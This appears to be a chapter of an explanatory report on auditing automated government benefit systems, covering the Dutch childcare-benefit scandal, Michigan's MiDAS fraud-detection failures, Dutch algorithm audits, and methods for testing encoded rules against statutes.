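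According to the Raad van State, most legal scholars who have written about the old reading since the reversal think it was wrong, and a minority defend it. Hardly any had criticised it before October 2019. The court concluded that it could and should have changed its reading sooner, and apologised to the parents.

A proportional rule would not have cancelled every debt. In the October 2019 case, the parents could not account for €8,016 of the €15,937 they had received for 2015, so they would still have had to repay about half. The rule would have made the most difference to parents like the mother in the example, who had paid nearly all her childcare costs.

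### What the parliamentary inquiry found

A parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded in its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the "basic principles of the rule of law were breached". It blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, and the lower house asked the Venice Commission why the checks had failed.

The Venice Commission thought Parliament was wrong to make the law deliberately harsh and to leave the courts little room to consider proportionality. But the law could be read in other ways, so the all-or-nothing rule was the authority's choice. Even the Council of State's judges had weighed proportionality in other disputes about means-tested benefits, including one in 2014.

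Information about the problem often did not reach people who could act on it. The authority's chief legal adviser warned of serious problems in an internal memo in 2017, but the authority did nothing with it, and Parliament saw the full text only in December 2020. Members of the governing parties who criticised ministers risked seeming disloyal, because coalitions often had very small majorities. The authority also seems to have withheld general instructions from the case files it gave to the courts.

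The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings "serious and systemic" but added that the rule-of-law mechanisms eventually seemed to have worked. That assessment is generous, because the highest court took eight years to change its position, and many parents were repaying debts throughout that time.

A similar failure came to light in Norway in 2019. The welfare agency had misread European law and wrongly refused benefits to people who travelled abroad. The courts, including the Supreme Court, had largely relied on the agency's reading, and some people went to prison for fraud they had not committed.

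Compensation for parents also came slowly. An advisory committee proposed a scheme for the families in the Ombudsman's investigation, and the 2020 law made it possible to compensate others, including people whom the authority had wrongly labelled as malicious or grossly negligent. In late 2020 the government announced that it would extend compensation to people it had treated wrongly over housing, healthcare and child benefits.

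### What a reviewer could have done before 2019

Suppose an auditor had examined 1,000 repayment demands in 2016. If officials had applied the all-or-nothing rule correctly, the demands would have passed both a conformity check and a lawfulness check based on the Council of State's judgments. An independent recalculation would not have helped, because the auditor would have had to read the law the same way and would also have put the mother's entitlement at zero.

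She could still have investigated how the court had reached its position. The State Advocate's 2009 advice and the Rotterdam judgments both supported a milder reading. This would not have entitled her to call the authority's decisions unlawful, but she could have reported that judges disagreed and that the highest court had given only limited reasons for its view.

She could also have measured the results by comparing each repayment with the amount the parent had failed to account for. In the January 2018 case, the year's benefit was about 90 times that amount. If she had found hundreds of cases like that, Parliament would have had grounds to change the law without waiting for the court.

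The Ombudsman's findings seem to have helped eventually. In October 2019 the judges cited publications by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council as evidence that strict laws and enforcement were causing families financial trouble. The Council of State has since asked the Ombudsman to pass on signs of problems in legislation or its enforcement, because complaints usually reach him long before an appeal reaches the court.

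## What public auditors tested in Michigan and the Netherlands

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a Michigan state agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and no human checked most of the accusations. The state's Auditor General reported on the system and the agency in 2016. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, including one that helps award housing benefit. Both offices can examine a system without first receiving a complaint.

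### How an auditor sets criteria

An auditor starts with a question, chooses criteria that would answer it, gathers evidence and reports where the evidence shows the criteria were not met. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General describes its performance audits as conclusions from evaluating "sufficient, appropriate evidence against criteria".

INTOSAI, the world body of national audit offices, publishes standards for public audits. ISSAI 400 sets out the principles of compliance auditing, and ISSAI 4000 sets out the detailed requirements. A compliance audit tests whether an activity follows the "authorities" that govern it. A performance audit, covered by ISSAI 300 and 3000, assesses whether a program is economical, efficient and effective. American state auditors generally follow similar standards from the federal Government Accountability Office.

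In the international auditing standards, "authorities" include policies, codes and agreed terms as well as statutes and regulations. An auditor can therefore follow the standards and still do only a conformity check, testing against the agency's policy without asking whether the policy is lawful.

Suppose an auditor has 200 files in which an agency found that the claimant had committed fraud. If she asks whether the agency handled appeals promptly, she may use the agency's own target as her criterion. If she asks whether its letters explained the accusation, she can use the legal rules on notice. To find out whether the claimants had committed fraud, she needs the legal definition of fraud and evidence of what each person knew and intended, so she could use the same files to answer the first question well and this one badly.

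Auditors usually have to leave the merits of policy alone, but they can still ask whether a particular person did what the law punishes, which is a question of compliance. Michigan law at the time added a 400% penalty to whatever a fraudulent claimant had to repay, according to *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who had represented claimants. Whether that was too harsh was a matter for the legislature, which later cut the penalty to 100%.

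### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) replaced a 30-year-old mainframe at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), puts its cost at about $44.4 million and says the agency wanted to save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Under the old system, a human had to review an accusation of fraud. MiDAS could look for discrepancies, send the claimant questions, decide that fraud had occurred and impose the penalty on its own.

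Many of the discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency often spread the quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and truthfully claims $300 a week for the other seven. Averaging puts his wages at $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so he appears to have worked while claiming $2,100 in benefits. With the 400% penalty, he would owe $10,500 plus interest. Robodebt made the same averaging mistake, but over a longer period and without the accusation of dishonesty.

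The system also often accused people without having all the information it needed. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained, reprinted in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, pointed to a major fault in importing data as the cause.

It was hard for people to correct any of this. The software reopened claims going back to 2007, and the agency sent many notices to addresses that people had left long ago, as Kohl describes. If someone didn't appeal within 30 days, the decision became "final", even if they had never received it. The agency could then take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Charette, the fund that held the agency's income from penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year.

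Kohl reports that the company that built MiDAS claimed the system was working as the state intended. If so, much of it would have passed a conformity check. The import fault is an exception, since the state presumably didn't intend it.

### What the 2016 audits reported

The Auditor General released a performance audit of MiDAS in February 2016 and another of the agency's services to claimants in April. The two audits later won a national award for their impact, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services* (2018).

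According to the February report, judges hearing appeals affirmed the agency's fraud findings only 8% of the time, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) recounts. They sided with the agency 21% of the time in other disputes. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

If judges uphold only one accusation in twelve, something is probably wrong with how the agency makes them. The other 92% is not an error rate, since people who appeal are not a random sample and judges had merely dismissed, modified or sent back some of the cases. An auditor can easily get the share upheld from the tribunal's records, without interpreting the statute herself, and use it to decide which files to open.

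In its response, the agency emphasised other parts of the audit and cited measures that would not have helped the man with six weeks' wages. It said the auditors had noted several improvements to "system security and access controls", that its servers had not been breached, and that it had already changed how MiDAS exchanged appeal cases with the hearing system.

The April audit dealt more directly with his problem. It found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A lawyer suing the agency said the audit also showed that MiDAS inferred fraud from answers to innocuous questions, such as whether someone had applied for benefits because they needed the money (InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against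 UI Agency*). Her lawsuit gave her a reason to read the audit that way, but the agency agreed with the auditor's findings.

### Two error rates

After the audits, Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, wrote to the governor insisting that the state review some 60,000 fraud cases cited in one audit. The agency started with cases that the computer had decided alone. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427, and FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people. According to the Associated Press (2017), the agency had overturned 20,965 of the findings and upheld 1,462, a 93% reversal rate.

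The agency finished the job the following August. The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |
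| Both groups, final count | 62,784 | About 70% |

So the well-known 93% is correct for the first batch, but 85% is the better figure for automated findings as a whole. If the first batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Kohl applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 wrong ones. The agency's final figures give about 44,000. (They leave out 4,955 cases that people had already taken to appeal.)

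These figures come from the agency's review of its own decisions, so they could be too low. They could also be too high, because the agency reversed some findings for lack of evidence, whether or not fraud had occurred. Partway through the second group, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave its reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had come from averaging wages over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, so the agency dropped the accusation unless the employer could supply weekly wages.

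Averaging had produced about a third of all the fraud findings in that group. Staff had been involved, but their review did not protect people when it relied on the same average.

In its final announcement in August, the agency gave a different main reason. It said that in most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The two explanations are compatible if the second mainly describes the cases the computer decided alone, which made up more than three-quarters of all reversals.

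If the August explanation is right, many of the overpayments were real, but the findings of fraud were unlawful. A woman who misunderstood a form and received $1,000 too much would owe the $1,000 but not the $4,000 penalty, because she had no intent to defraud. A reviewer who only recalculated her benefit would have confirmed the overpayment, but would still have needed to check her intent.

### How the errors came to light

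Lawyers and advocates noticed the problem before the auditors reported, because so many of the accused were appealing and winning. The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued in April 2015. Its lead attorney complained that the agency's notices didn't identify the source of the alleged discrepancy, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015). That August, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) described "a mounting chorus of critics".

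The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings the same month, six months before the first audit came out, but it continued to defend the old ones. The audits gave Levin an official count of cases to demand a review of, but they came too late to uncover the scandal. An agreement in a federal lawsuit then committed the agency to the changes it had made since August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

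In a separate class action, *Bauserman*, claimants sought damages, alleging that the agency had violated their right to due process and collected money unlawfully (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022)). An appeal court dismissed the case in 2017 because they had sued too late. The case then went to the state's Supreme Court, which held in July 2022, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages when the state infringes their constitutional rights and the law provides no other remedy (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022)).

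Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people had joined (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024), so the average was about $6,250 before legal fees. Kohl writes that the agency was still pursuing others who had missed the 30-day deadline.

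Due process is mainly about notice and a chance to respond, so a court could find that the agency had violated it without deciding whether averaging could prove that someone had worked. Neither the agency's staff nor its software had checked whether the averaging rule was valid, and the federal Department of Labor eventually rejected it.

### When Michigan's auditors tested the rules

The Auditor General has since examined the agency's rules directly. During the pandemic, the agency let people qualify for a federal benefit for reasons that the federal government did not accept, and the Auditor General reported on those eligibility criteria in November 2021. The state was unlikely to recover the money, because the audit put the fault solely on the agency and not on the claimants, according to WHMI's *Bollin Says Audit Reveals "Incompetence" At UIA*. (The agency's director at the start of the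 pandemic was Steve Gray, who as a law professor had been one of the critics of MiDAS.)

An ordinary state audit office checked whether the business rules were lawful. This check was probably easier than most because Congress had listed the reasons that qualified, so the auditors could compare one list with another without having to resolve a disputed reading of the law or work out what anyone had intended.

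A December 2023 audit also concluded that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly and charged too little in fraud penalties, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Claimants had no reason to appeal a penalty that was too small, so the appeal figures that exposed the false accusations could not have revealed this error.

### The Dutch audit framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit approached algorithms more systematically. When it began, the Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for them, so the Court developed one in consultation with government organisations. It published the framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework has five parts:

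- **Governance and accountability:** whether the organisation knows what the algorithm is for and who is responsible for it
- **Model and data:** whether the algorithm works as intended, on suitable data and without bias
- **Privacy:** whether the organisation complies with data protection law
- **IT general controls:** who can get into the system and change it, and how the organisation protects it
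- **Ethics:** whether people are treated fairly and can find out how the algorithm affects them.

For its 2022 audit, the Court picked nine algorithms that were in use, looking for a large effect on citizens or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a spread of types and policy areas. Some did simple jobs, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine. Others made decisions partly on their own, such as whether someone was medically fit to drive. Three met all the basic requirements. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) describes failings at the other six organisations:

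| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | Also outsourced that way; the office could not verify the results |
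| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on pandemic support for businesses | Weak IT general controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT general controls |

The Court's summary does not describe any recalculation of a housing benefit or a pension from the statute that governs it. The closest it comes to a finding of wrong results is the passport photographs, where the office could not tell whether the algorithm was right. The framework tests algorithms against one body of law, data protection, but an organisation can comply with that law and still pay a tenant the wrong amount.

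The Court explains the audit with the example of Sandra, who applies for housing benefit. If the algorithm finds that she meets all the conditions, the government pays her automatically. Otherwise, an official looks at her application. The Court says it wants Sandra and thousands of others to "get what they are entitled to", but its findings about the department would not show whether she had.

If the department's business rules are based on a misreading of the statute, Sandra would still get too little after the department fixed its access controls, documented every code change and passed the next audit. The tax authority's all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefits would have done as much damage on a perfectly secure system.

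### Why auditors look at controls

A general framework lets an audit office compare very different algorithms. Auditors can ask who is able to change the code whether the algorithm handles traffic fines, passport photographs or pensions, but checking the results against the law would require a specialist in each field. Starting with general requirements was sensible for an office whose government had no common ones. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, in INTOSAI's journal, presents the Dutch framework as a practical aid for audit offices that had few guidelines for assessing whether governments were using algorithms "in a responsible and lawful manner".

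The work also fits what the Court of Audit normally does. Irrgang (2021), in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, explained that the Court's yearly audits examine how ministers account for spending, operational management and policy results. Weak access controls clearly fall under operational management. Responsibility for a disputed reading of the housing benefit statute could be less clear, and the Court would risk contradicting the judges if it took a position.

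Auditors also have a good technical reason to check the controls. A test of an algorithm's results covers only the version of the code they tested. If the organisation doesn't know who can alter the code, those results may not hold next month. Auditors who skip the controls would have to retest the results much more often.

But controls are also easier for auditors and agencies to deal with than the lawfulness of the rules. The Dutch state secretary for digitisation acted immediately on the 2022 audit, and Michigan's agency said it had already started on most of the February 2016 recommendations. An agency can tighten access to a database without admitting that it owes anyone money. If an auditor reports that a business rule is unlawful, the agency may have to reopen thousands of decisions, so it has much more reason to resist. Auditors who judge their success by how many recommendations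 agencies accept may come to favour findings about controls.

The Court warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Machine learning and the 2024 survey

In 2020, the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a guide to systems that learn from data and may have no written rules. It covers project management, data, model development and performance in use, including whether the model treats groups fairly.

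A high accuracy score may show only that a model matches the agency's past decisions, as with Revenue NSW's model of vulnerable debtors. If Michigan had trained a model on its fraud findings from 2014, the model would probably have flagged people for fraud when they had worked for part of a quarter. It would have scored well against other findings from 2014 but badly against the agency's own review three years later. An auditor given an accuracy figure should ask who decided the correct answers, and under which reading of the law.

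By 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit had moved from examining individual algorithms to counting the government's AI systems. It found 433 that organisations were using or had tested. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). Most organisations had no more than three. The police had 23 and the benefits agency UWV had ten, including one that predicts who will have no income when a benefit ends (NL Times, *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear*, 2024).

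For about half of the systems, nobody had properly assessed the risks. "You can only control the risks when you know them," Irrgang said. Only 5% were in the government's public register of algorithms, so a lawyer or journalist who wanted to question one of the others first had to find out that it existed.

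## Testing encoded rules against the statute

A reviewer can test an agency's rules directly if she has the statute, the business rules and a way to run cases through the software. In the invented example of a parents' allowance, the statute requires a parent to have the child for at least 35% of the year's nights, but the agency counts only the 280 nights of school term, so it wrongly refuses the father with 145 nights.

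The reviewer could work through six steps:

1. Get a reading of the statute from a lawyer who has not seen the agency's rules.
2. Build a table that links each provision to a business rule and to the code.
3. Draw a random sample of real decisions and recalculate them by hand.
4. Write a second program from the statute and compare its results with the agency's.
5. Test cases at the boundaries, and pairs of cases whose results must stand in a known relation.
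6. Turn the rulings of tribunals and courts into test cases.

The legal reading comes first because the other steps depend on it. If the lawyer also assumes that only term nights count, the recalculation and the second program will repeat the agency's mistake.

### Reading the law before the manual

The lawyer should write down her interpretation of the statute before she opens the agency's policy manual, because the agency's interpretation will seem natural once she has read it. Nothing in "nights in a year" excludes the holidays. She should also calculate that 35% of 365 is 127.75, so a parent needs 128 nights, or 129 in a leap year. Then she should list the questions the wording doesn't settle, such as whether a night the child spends at her grandmother's counts as the father's.

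Having two lawyers read the statute separately is better than relying on one. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites an experiment in which legally trained people turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Where the two lawyers differ, the agency probably had to choose an interpretation too. The reviewer can ask who made that choice and why. If the point affects many people, she can get counsel's opinion and publish it, as the New South Wales Ombudsman did.

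### From provision to rule to code

Suppose the invented statute also lets the agency count a night in hospital as a night with the parent. The table might then look like this:

| Provision | Business rule | Code | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 35% of the nights in a year | Divide term nights by 280 | Matches the rule | The rule is narrower than the statute |
| The agency "may" count a night in hospital | None | None | The software leaves out a discretion |
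| None | Refuse if the form is over 14 days late | Matches the rule | Nothing authorises the refusal |

The reviewer should fill in the table by working from the statute to the code, to find provisions that no rule carries out, and from the code to the statute, to find rules that no provision supports. DEWR had no such table when Parliament amended its Act in 2022.

Some tools produce the table as programmers write the code. In Catala, a programming language that French researchers designed for legislation, each piece of code sits beside the provision it implements. *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022) prints the French housing-benefit rules in this form. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes using a language model to translate statutes into Python, with a "paper trail" from each provision to the code.

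Catala is part of a wider movement called rules as code, in which governments write rules in a form that computers can run, ideally while drafting the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to a 2018 New Zealand program. Denmark has required new legislation to be ready for digital use since 2018, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala. In 2020 a New South Wales department coded a regulation on community gaming, and the state's consumer regulator used that code to build a compliance tool. Official code would save a reviewer much of the work in step 2, but she would still need to interpret the statute herself, because officials can misread it just as easily when they write it in Catala.

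### How many cases to recalculate

Suppose 2% of the agency's refusals are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen refusal is right is 0.98, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The reviewer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so the chance of finding none must be 5% or less:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

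She therefore needs 149 cases. The number depends heavily on how rare the errors are:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 18% | 16 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a large caseload. If the agency made only 1,000 refusals and 20 were wrong, checking 138 would be enough, because each correct refusal she checks raises the share of wrong ones among the rest.

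In the example, the school-term rule makes 18% of refusals wrong, so 16 files would probably reveal it, provided she asks those parents about holiday nights. The calculation also assumes she recognises every error she sees. If she catches only four in five errors, she needs 186 cases to detect the 2% rate.

Finding an error is easier than measuring how common errors are. If the reviewer finds three errors in 149 cases, her best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 5.8%. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 cases. If she finds no errors in 149 cases, she can report with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of refusals are wrong on her reading of the statute.

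She should also draw a separate sample of grants. But random samples often miss faults that affect few people. If a fault affects one case in 2,000, a sample of 149 will miss it 93% of the time. She has to construct test cases to find such faults.

### Writing a second program from the statute

The second program for the allowance is a single line that adds the term and holiday nights, divides by 365, and grants the allowance if the result is at least 0.35. A parent can have 0 to 280 term nights and 0 to 85 holiday nights, which makes 24,166 combinations. A computer can run all of them through both programs almost instantly.

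The programs disagree on 2,005 combinations. The agency's software wrongly refuses 1,540 and wrongly grants 465. Every combination it wrongly refuses has fewer than 98 term nights and at least 31 holiday nights, so the reviewer can tell which rule to check. The disagreements make up about 8% of the combinations, but the share of parents affected may differ because some combinations are much more common than others.

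Real benefits involve too many combinations of household circumstances to test them all, so Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, built 68,983 realistic households from Pennsylvania census data. They used these to test "Do I Qualify?", a state website that tells people which benefits they are likely to get. A researcher trained in both law and computer science turned the eligibility rules into Python. A script then entered each household into the website, taking an average of 11.5 seconds each, and recorded the answers.

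| Benefit | Households the website found eligible | Households the researchers' code found eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Free or cheaper school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |

The results are ranges because the website didn't collect all the information the law requires, so the researchers wrote a strict and a generous version of some rules. The child-care result doesn't depend on which version is right, because the website rejected every household. The researchers entered ten of the eligible households by hand to check that their script wasn't at fault, and the website rejected those too. For school meals, it accepted a family of five with an income of $828,500, when the limit was $55,815.

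One of the subtler faults involved a schoolchild's wages, which the food-assistance rules exclude if the child is under 18 and lives with a parent. In one test household, the parents earned $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000, against a limit of $41,200. The website evidently counted the son's wages, because it refused the family but accepted it when a researcher changed those wages to zero.

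The audit was limited as a check on lawfulness because Escher and Banovic took the food and cash assistance rules from the state department's own manuals. They took only the child-care and school-meal rules from state and federal regulations. If the food manual misstated the law and the website followed it, the audit would have missed the error. The cash manual still described a program that the legislature had ended a month before the test, but the researchers noticed and left that program out. The website also gave only advice, so the audit doesn't show how many families the state refused.

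### Coding French housing benefits

France pays about €18 billion a year in housing benefits to more than 5.5 million recipients. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, wanted to compare the family benefits agency's code with the law. The agency had published the code of its older system, written in COBOL, an old programming language, but the researchers found it unreadable. The agency had not published the code of a newer system. The researchers therefore wrote their own version in the programming language Catala, working from 106 pages of legislation and regulations.

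A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing code together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. They produced 7,000 lines of code, and the team estimated the total work at one and a half to two person-months. The cost of that work is very small compared with the sums the code controls, and an audit office could afford to do the same for its country's largest benefits.

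Two of the errors reported in *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* were in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another omitted a table of figures. The government corrected both in July 2022. The paper also identifies programming choices that had drawn little notice, which it sorts into imprecision, simplification and making something invisible. For example, the application form asked for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier.

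However, Bae points out that the team found these choices by analysing the law and interviewing officials, not by comparing its results with the agency's. The exercise therefore doesn't show whether the agency pays people the right amounts. An ombudsman who can compel an agency to produce documents could make that comparison by asking for a few thousand anonymised cases and running them through the public code.

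The interviews also showed that the agency had little supervision. The ministries responsible for it could not see its source code and did not have the expertise to inspect or replicate it. They set targets for the agency to improve, but the agency chose what those targets were. If the agency told a ministry that it could not program a regulation, the ministry rewrote the regulation.

An earlier Catala project covered French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and various orders. *Closing the Loop* (2026) says the project found a bug in the benefits agency's own software, but *Catala* (2021), which reports the project, places the discrepancy in OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits. When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but a reviewer has to check the statute to find out which.

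### Boundary cases and related pairs

Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a rule, so the reviewer should test the allowance with 127 and 128 nights in an ordinary year, and 128 and 129 in a leap year. Suppose the agency corrects its rule to count all nights, but the new code rounds the share to the nearest whole percent before comparing it with 35. A parent with 127 nights in an ordinary year has 34.8%, which rounds up to 35%, so the software wrongly pays her. Very few parents have exactly 127 nights, so a random sample would probably miss this error.

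Software can find many such edges automatically. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of facts, records the conditions that led to the result, and works out new facts that would make the program follow a different path. The tool was tested on the housing-benefit program, which had by then grown to 19,655 lines. It generates the test cases, but a lawyer still has to decide what the results should be.

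Sometimes a tester can find an error without knowing the correct result. In metamorphic testing, she runs two related cases and checks the relation between their results. For example, one father has his child for 130 nights, all in term, and another has his for 45 nights in term and 85 in the holidays. Every night counts the same under the statute, so both fathers should get the same result. The agency's software gives the first father 46% and grants the allowance, but gives the second 16% and refuses it. The tester can tell that at least one result is wrong without deciding whether 130 nights is enough.

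The test must check a relation that the suspected error would break. An extra night should never make a parent lose the allowance, but the school-term rule satisfies that relation, so checking it would not reveal the error.

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing American tax returns, in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022). They wrote 16 relations with legal and tax experts. One was based on the rule that married people who filed separately could not get the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, for the 2020 tax year. If two such returns are identical except that only one claims the credit, the program must give the same tax result for both.

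The 2020 version of the program broke this relation in 16,381 of 19,936 tests. It also failed all 18,258 tests of the income limit for couples filing jointly, because it let couples above the limit benefit from the credit. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test that the researchers could run. These results don't show what share of taxpayers would be affected, because the researchers designed the tests to look for people who should not get the credit.

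For the 2021 tax year, Congress allowed some couples who filed separately to claim the credit, and the program began to pass the test although nobody had corrected it. At DEWR, an amendment had the opposite effect and made unchanged software unlawful. Testers therefore need to update their relations whenever the law changes and run them again on the existing code.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues stopped testing a case after it passed 90 times in a row. If 5% of the related cases failed, the chance of 90 straight passes would be 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. This is the same calculation as the sampling one, with a different error rate and a stricter standard of confidence.

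The metamorphic relations came from the tax authority's publications, so the tests partly checked whether the software conformed to those publications. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) extends the method to the Pennsylvania benefits website.

### Rulings as test cases

A tribunal decision contains the facts and legal result needed for a test case. Suppose a tribunal finds that a father with 50 term nights and 80 holiday nights is entitled to the allowance, but when the reviewer enters his facts, the software returns a refusal. After correcting the error, the agency should keep the case and run it before every new release to check that a programmer hasn't accidentally reintroduced the error.

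Turning tribunal decisions into software tests would have helped at the Department of Human Services, where the appeals staff could not read all 13,000 decisions a year. If someone had written a test based on Terry Carney's first Robodebt decision, the software would have failed it in March 2017. The department could still have ignored the failure, but a reviewer could have asked to see the test results.

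The agency's own test cases are less useful for checking encoded rules against the statute, because they reflect the agency's interpretation of it. Bae describes a set written by lawyers in the French tax administration. Researchers rebuilt the tax program, and their version passed all 476 usable cases for 2018, which shows that it reproduced the administration's interpretation.

Rulings can also be wrong. In *Chaplin*, the tribunal's view of when a man had earned his pay was rejected on appeal. In the Netherlands, tests based on rulings from any year between 2012 and 2018 would have confirmed the all-or-nothing rule. A reviewer should record each ruling's date, the court that gave it and the version of the law it applied, and remove the test if a higher court disagrees.

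### What questioning exposed in Arkansas

Lawyers can sometimes test a rule just by making an expert explain it. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment of how many hours of home care disabled people needed with an algorithm, as *Medicaid Home-Based Care* recounts. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help getting out of bed and bathing. She and others lost hours of care, and a legal aid lawyer took the state to court.

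Questioning during the litigation revealed that the software company had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave people the wrong number of hours of care, according to Lecher. In both cases the software did not do what the algorithm's designers intended, so an ordinary conformity check should have caught the errors before anybody lost care. The AI Incident Database also records that small changes in the inputs produced wildly different results, which testing pairs of similar cases would have shown.

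The courts ruled without needing to decide how many hours anyone should get. In February 2017 a judge barred the state from reassessing the plaintiffs and cutting their hours under the system. The order, which the Arkansas Department of Human Services quotes, protected only the named plaintiffs. In May 2018 state judge Wendell Griffen ruled that Arkansas had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules, Arkansas Online reported. The state could in principle have given proper notice and adopted the same formula again.

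Correcting the code would not have settled whether the formula gave people enough care. Upturn's *Public Benefits* page describes a study of home-care algorithms in American states that found the algorithms are not designed to meet people's needs and are "political and budgetary tools". If so, a state can encode its formula correctly and still give someone too little help to get out of bed.

### Language models that write or check rules

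Language models can now do much of the slow work in these steps, such as drafting a second program or listing the exceptions in a long regulation. Measuring how well they do this work is harder, because somebody has to supply the correct answers.

Code that runs can still be wrong. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, turned French tax law into Catala code, and 88.8% of the code had valid syntax. That figure doesn't measure whether the code matched the law. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested both the validity of code and the accuracy of its answers by having models turn legal reasoning problems into code for a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. Claude's code was valid every time after it had a chance to fix errors, but 25.5% of its answers were wrong.

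Models can also apply rules directly, without writing code. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this on nested exceptions, in which one exception lifts a condition and a further exception restores it. Benefit law has many of these. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong under an invented law on spacecraft, each time rejecting somebody who qualified. It got none of the seven right when tested ten times on each. A more detailed prompt reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful acceptances.

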